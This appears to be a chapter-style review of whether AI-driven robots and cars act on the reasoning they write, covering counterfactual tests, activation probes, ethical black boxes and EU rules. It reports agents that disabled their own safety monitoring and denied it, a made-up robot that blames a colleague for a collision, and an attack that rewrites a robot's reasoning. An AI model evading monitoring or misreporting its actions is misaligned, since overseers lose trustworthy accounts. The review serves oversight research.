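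In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. A robot might perform better after learning to write about its task and still not act on what it writes. They also distinguish two standards of evidence for faithfulness. *Behavioural* faithfulness requires the text, the scene and the movement to be consistent, which an observer can judge from recordings. *Mechanistic* faithfulness requires the movement to depend on the text, which can be established only by changing the text and checking whether the movement changes.

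### Rewriting what a car says it will do

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran this test on four driving models. They kept the camera images fixed, edited each model's reasoning, and had the model generate a new path. One edit changed the decision, for example from nudging left around a stopped truck to nudging right. Other edits deleted the reasoning or replaced it with meaningless filler.

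A network may react slightly to any change of wording, so they compared each edit with a paraphrase that kept the meaning. If *d* is the average distance between the new path and the original one, the effect of an edit in a given scene is

Δ(edit) = *d*(edit) − *d*(paraphrase)

They then divided this by the change that resulted from blanking the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model, changing the stated decision moved the path by 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did, and blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 m, so the relative effect was about 19%. The table gives this figure for each model, along with how often the unedited path went to the side that the model had stated:

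| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of changing the decision | Path matched the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% | 19% | 71 of 155 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | −1% | too few cases |

(The figures for ORION come from a different set of scenes.)

Consistency between a robot's explanations and its actions is weak evidence that the explanations are reliable. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction 89% of the time, but deleting the text changed the path more than reversing the stated decision did. The match could come from the driving instruction AutoVLA also receives, since an instruction to turn left could make it both write "left" and go left without one causing the other.

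The two Alpamayo models showed the opposite pattern. Their paths responded more to the content of the text but matched the stated side only about half the time, which is chance level. This may partly be a weakness of the test, which used the end of the path to determine the side. A car that moves slightly left on a road curving right can still finish to the right of where it was heading. Comparing the path with the centre of the lane would be a fairer measure.

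Manalu and colleagues also edited the images with software to remove the object cited as the reason in a model's output. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, so it reflected what the cameras showed. In some scenes, however, the reasoning changed while the path stayed almost the same, so the reasoning was a useful and accurate description of the road but didn't explain why the car went where it did.

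Other tests of Alpamayo-1.5 give conflicting results on how much the text matters. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), rationales that prescribed incompatible manoeuvres left its path unchanged, though the test used only one scene. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to predict, while Alpamayo-1.5 was still writing, whether the finished reasoning would be correct, and to steer the choice of words when it probably wouldn't be. This raised the share of correct reasoning, as judged by another AI model, from 75.9% to 90.0%. In the 300 simulated scenes where the unsteered car had strayed furthest from the recorded human path, steering reduced the share with collisions from 15.3% to 10.7%.

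Only the text had changed, so the fall in collisions is good evidence that the text affects the driving, but weaker evidence that the car does what it says. Karnik and colleagues also report that steering increased statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total speed reduction after such statements from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s. If these totals are sums over all the statements, the average reduction was less than half a centimetre per second, and a passenger who heard "slowing down" would not have noticed it.

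### Rewriting what a robot arm says it will do

Karnik and colleagues ran the same kind of study on DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm and writes new reasoning before each sequence of ten movements. They compared every stated intention to grasp or release something with what the gripper's fingers did next. The fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they moved by no more than 2 mm.

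Cases in which the gripper did not move are ambiguous, because a robot that has generated the text "grasp the bowl" may need several sequences to reach it. Contradictions between the text and the gripper's movement are harder to excuse. When the text announced a release, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in only 8.7%. A person with a hand under the object would be badly misled.

Correcting the text didn't help the arm complete more tasks either. Steering raised the share of correct statements about the grasp from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm completed 78.3% of its tasks, compared with 78.9% before. In another test on 100 episodes, it completed 86% with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with none. These differences are too small to rank the conditions, but they don't suggest that the arm needs correct reasoning.

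An earlier experiment on the same model found a large effect. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, swapped the names of objects, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They made the swap in the person's instruction, in the robot's reasoning, or in both, and ran 600 episodes of each combination:

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
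|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Wrong object | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct | 59.3% |

The robot received the same wrong instruction in the last two rows, but replacing its reasoning with a correct version raised success by 47.8 percentage points. The text therefore influences the movement rather than merely accompanying it. Trinh and colleagues had predicted before the run that success would come within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it was still 38 points below, so the reasoning contributes much less to the task than they expected.

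The two studies' results probably differ because of the tasks. Trinh and colleagues used a set in which all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so the robot can identify the right one only from words. In three other sets, where the scene reveals more of the task, swapping the names in the reasoning had lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. With 100 episodes, Karnik and colleagues could also have missed an effect of up to about ten points. The results suggest that DeepThinkVLA's text helps determine which object it goes for when the scene leaves this open, but is a poor guide to what its hand is about to do. A supervisor could reasonably stop the arm after reading the name of the wrong object, but it would be unwise to reach in after reading that the arm is about to let go.

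If people can correct a robot by changing the text of its reasoning, an attacker could misdirect it the same way. Someone who gained access to the software between the reasoning and the movement could redirect the arm without changing the person's instruction. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual safeguards, such as filtering or confirming instructions, don't check the reasoning.

Researchers have also tested whether a robot's movements depend on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes the model produce a movement after only part of its reasoning, and treats a large difference from the normal movement as a sign of faithfulness. The problem with this measure, as the results for AutoVLA show, is that removing text can change a movement a lot even when the meaning of the text hardly matters.

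### Making the movement match the words

Engineers can try to make a robot's movements follow its written plan. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a robot write a plan, generate several candidate movements and simulate the outcome of each. A vision-language model then picked the outcome that best matched the plan. The method performed up to 15% better than earlier methods on tasks that required new combinations of skills.

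In this system, the text is a commitment to what the robot will do next. A person can check the robot's actions against "Now I need to pick up the soup", even though the sentence doesn't explain why the network prefers one movement to another. Someone deciding whether to intervene may find a dependable commitment more useful than an accurate account of how the network chose the movement. However, the method needs a good simulator and can only choose among the movements that the policy proposes. If every candidate picks up the cream cheese, the robot should stop and report that none of them fits the plan.

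Foutter and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch through training. They built a critic that checks five links between the scene, the description, the justification, the decision and the path, and they rewarded a driving model for passing these checks. On held-out German roads, 61.4% of the model's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was about 4% larger.

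Gemini, Google's model, labelled the critic's training data and also judged the final results, so part of the gain may come from learning Gemini's preferences. The test on unexpected hazards used only 66 scenes, into which Foutter and colleagues edited fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars. They counted how often a model both recognised the hazard and responded because of it. Their model did so in about five scenes (7.6%) and Alpamayo-1.5 in about three (4.6%). In one scene, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up.

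Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for mechanistic faithfulness. Training for consistency could even make oversight harder. Contradictions between a model's text and its path are the easiest way for an observer to notice that the text did not cause the path, and they disappear if the model learns to write text that always matches the path.

### Changing the robot's internal state

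When a network writes no reasoning, researchers can change its activations, the numbers it computes internally. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded a policy's activations during one task and copied them into the same policy while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. With the policy π0.5, the simulated robot followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

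They repeated the experiment on a physical arm. When they copied in the activations for one of two tasks, the arm did that task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It almost never did the task when they added random activations of the same size. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm still reached for the recorded position in all 50 runs, even when its hand closed on nothing.

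Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements toward fixed places rather than a concept of the object, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. They copied activations from the last two of 18 layers in the part of the network that generates movements. The network has presumably computed most of the movement by then, so copying those activations is close to copying the movement itself. Without the copied activations, the arm went to the object's new position, so the policy does use visual input.

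Their simpler tests are more worrying for anyone who relies on explanations. When they told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 episodes, even though a basic classifier could identify the type of instruction from the policy's activations more than 99% of the time. The network had information about the instruction but largely did not act on it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a target that researchers can recover from a policy's activations and a target that controls its movements. An explanation generator that read the target from the activations could therefore report a goal that the robot was not pursuing.

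### Errors that the activations reveal

An overseer might try to monitor the robot's activations instead of relying on its words. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested this idea on small language models doing multi-step arithmetic. They secretly replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to detect the change from the model's activations.

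The researchers measured the probe by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen corrupted problem higher than a clean one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored above 0.98 on all five versions of the models. There was almost no sign of the corruption in what the models wrote. The four that answered without extended reasoning never expressed doubt unprompted. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating, the models mostly used the two ends of the scale, and their answers were wrong about equally often at both.

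The same probe could not predict whether the final answer would be wrong, scoring between 0.47 and 0.53 on that task, so the case for monitoring activations is weaker than it looks. Correcting the planted error didn't help much either, because it spoiled right answers nearly as often as it fixed wrong ones.

Nobody has shown that the result carries over to robots. If it does, a probe might detect that a robot's belief about a door is inconsistent with what the robot sees, even when the robot reports high confidence. That would be a good reason to look at the door again, but nobody could tell from it whether the robot was about to fail. The probe also needs training examples in which someone knows what is wrong, so it has the same difficulty with unforeseen problems as hand-written alignment checkers.

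Evidence from software agents is another reason not to rely on an AI system's own account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), agents running on OpenAI's models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, and one of them then denied doing so. The UK's AI Security Institute also warns, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that several properties that let people monitor AI systems, including through their written reasoning, are weakening.

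### The ethical black box

A flight recorder lets aircraft investigators find out what happened without depending on the pilot's memory. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an equivalent for robots, which they called an ethical black box. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that records all relevant data, including the internal states of any component that makes ethical decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offers a draft open standard for recording a robot's sensor readings, motor activity and control decisions.

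The recorder adds most when investigators compare it with what the robot says. Suppose the office robot bumps into a colleague and explains, "I braked as soon as I saw her, but she stepped back into me." An invented log of the incident might look like this:

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 14:02:06.2 | Person detected 2.1 m ahead |
| 14:02:06.3 | Keep speed. Reason: person expected to move clear |
| 14:02:07.9 | Stop. Reason: person within 0.5 m |
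| 14:02:08.4 | Bumper contact. Distance travelled since stop command: 0.3 m |

An investigator would split the robot's account into separate claims and check each one. The robot was half a metre away when it began to brake and travelled only 0.3 m before the collision, so the colleague did move about 0.2 m toward it. But the robot waited 1.7 seconds after seeing her before it braked, because it expected her to move. Its explanation left out the decision to wait, which mattered most, and blamed her. The remedy is to change how the robot predicts people's movements, which an investigator could learn from the log but not from the explanation.

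The second entry is the valuable one, but a robot controlled by a single network may not be able to produce it. Its log could still hold the camera images, the movements, the software version and the random seed. Investigators could then rerun the network on the same images, remove the person from some of them, and see whether the movement changes. Johnson's Debrief program used this method in 1994 to find the reasons for a simulated pilot's decisions. After an accident, the method would let investigators test a robot's explanation without relying on it.

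A log offers little protection against a false account if the robot's own software can edit the log or switch off the recorder. The log can also contain the same errors as the robot's explanation. If the camera misses a colleague, neither will include her until the bumper touches her, so investigators also need witnesses.

In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out an accident involving a wearable robot and other volunteers investigate it. The investigators had to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They interviewed the injured person and the witnesses and considered their testimony alongside data from the robot's black box. The robot did not explain its actions. The exercise would be worth repeating with a talking robot, to see whether a fluent explanation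 helps the investigators or draws their attention away from the black box data.

A robot that works in someone's home and keeps every image for a future inquiry is also a surveillance device. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* leaves open what the box should record, how often and for how long, and how to protect people's privacy.

### What standards and laws require

IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary engineering standard for transparency in autonomous systems, starts from the fact that different people need different information. It treats users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings as separate groups, and it defines levels of transparency for each, from 0 (none) to 5. A designer can use the levels to specify a new robot or to assess an existing one. For users, they are roughly:

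1. A manual with example situations and general principles of operation.
2. Interactive training or a simulation in which users can rehearse.
3. A way to ask why the robot did what it just did.
4. A way to ask what the robot would do in a given situation.
5. A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs.

Explainable agency begins at level 3. Level 4 is closest to the example of a user asking the office robot whether it can fetch a book. The standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest and relevant to the causes of behaviour, so an invented explanation wouldn't qualify. Anyone who wants evidence that a robot meets this requirement should ask for tests like those on the driving models, since the fluent answers a button produces look the same whether or not they are faithful.

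The EU's AI Act sets binding rules on transparency and human oversight, but they apply only to systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider to design such a system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that describe its capabilities and limitations. The instructions must cover its accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could create risks and, where applicable, any features that help explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Neither article requires the system to explain itself in conversation, and a good manual, a display and a stop button could satisfy much of both.

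The office robot might not count as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a machine is high-risk if the machine needs an independent safety assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the regulated product itself. A learned system that detects people and stops the wheels could qualify, while software that decides how to hold a book probably would not. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so the current dates should be checked in the text in force.

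The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, comes closest to requiring explainable agency. Its ergonomic requirements cover machines that have some autonomy and whose behaviour is designed to evolve. Where relevant, such a machine must respond to people appropriately, for example in words or gestures, and tell operators what it is going to do and why in a way they can understand. Because this duty to explain covers only planned actions, a robot would have to announce that it is about to cross a corridor but would not have to explain a collision afterwards.

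For past decisions, the regulation requires that machines of this kind be able to record data on the decisions of software that performs safety functions, and that the data remain available for a year. However, the stated purpose is only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine meets the requirements. This provision gives an injured colleague no direct right to see the record. The regulation also doesn't require anyone to check the robot's announcements against its recorded decisions, which is the comparison that would reveal an unfaithful explanation.

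### Whether proven reliability is enough

Some philosophers think explanations are the wrong thing to ask for. Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine has long relied on treatments without understanding why they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and they were right to, because experience and trials showed that it worked. London values careful testing that shows a system is accurate and safe more than an explanation, especially if a more explainable system is less accurate.

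Much of the evidence on robots supports this argument. A tested success rate would be far more useful than stated intentions to a person with a hand under DeepThinkVLA's gripper. But testing a robot is harder than the comparison with medicine suggests. If a robot completes *n* runs without injuring anyone, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true injury rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 safe runs, the rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 safe runs, and engineers may have to repeat them after a software update.

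A test also covers only the conditions that someone included or that happened to occur, while a robot's limits often appear in conditions that nobody foresaw. Grant and colleagues trained a policy that reliably put a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. Its success rate in the original layout would not have predicted this failure.

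An explanation can help people predict what a robot can do in cases nobody has tested. For example, someone who knows how high the robot's arm reaches can rule out every higher shelf. This works only if the explanation is faithful and the robot represents the condition that matters, and a robot can miss a condition such as poor light as easily as a tester can. People therefore still need tests to check the explanations, though they can use the explanations to choose which tests to run next.

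Scott Robbins, also writing in 2019, objects that the demand for explanations should apply to decisions with serious consequences for someone, not to every machine that contains AI. Nobody needs to know why a robot picked up the blue cup first, for example. Robbins also argues that to judge whether a machine's reasons are acceptable, people need to know which reasons are acceptable for that decision. But if they know that, he says, they could program those reasons directly and wouldn't need an opaque learned system.

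The first point is sound, and it would spare people many tedious explanations. The catch is less convincing for robots, because people can often recognise a bad reason without being able to list all the good ones. Anyone can see that a robot made a mistake if it braked because of a shadow, even though nobody could list every legitimate reason to brake. Also, much of what a robot needs to explain is a physical limit, and in those cases the listener wants to know what to change and isn't judging whether the reason was acceptable.

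John Zerilli and colleagues argued in the same year that critics hold machines to a higher standard than people. People explain their decisions by citing beliefs and goals, and nobody inspects a judge's neurons, even though these explanations are often incomplete or made up afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues reasoned that if such explanations are good enough from a judge or a driver, they should be good enough from a machine, and that demanding to see its inner workings is a double standard.

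An explanation doesn't have to describe every computation. "I stopped because someone was in the way" is detailed enough for most listeners. The tests in this section don't require more detail than that. They check whether the robot would have behaved differently if the stated reason had been absent. If a robot announces one action and takes another about half the time, people can't rely on what it says to oversee it.

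People have reasons to treat a robot's explanations differently from a person's. They can judge roughly what another person can see, lift or reach because they have similar bodies, but this intuition fails with a robot that can recite whole books yet can't pick up a glossy one. A fault in a neural network also affects every robot running it at the same time, whereas a driver's bad habit affects only that driver. When the stakes are high, society doesn't rely only on people's accounts either, which is why airliners carry flight recorders. Robots are easier to check in one respect, because an engineer with a complete log can rerun the network on the same moment with a pedestrian removed, as often as necessary, which is impossible with a human driver.
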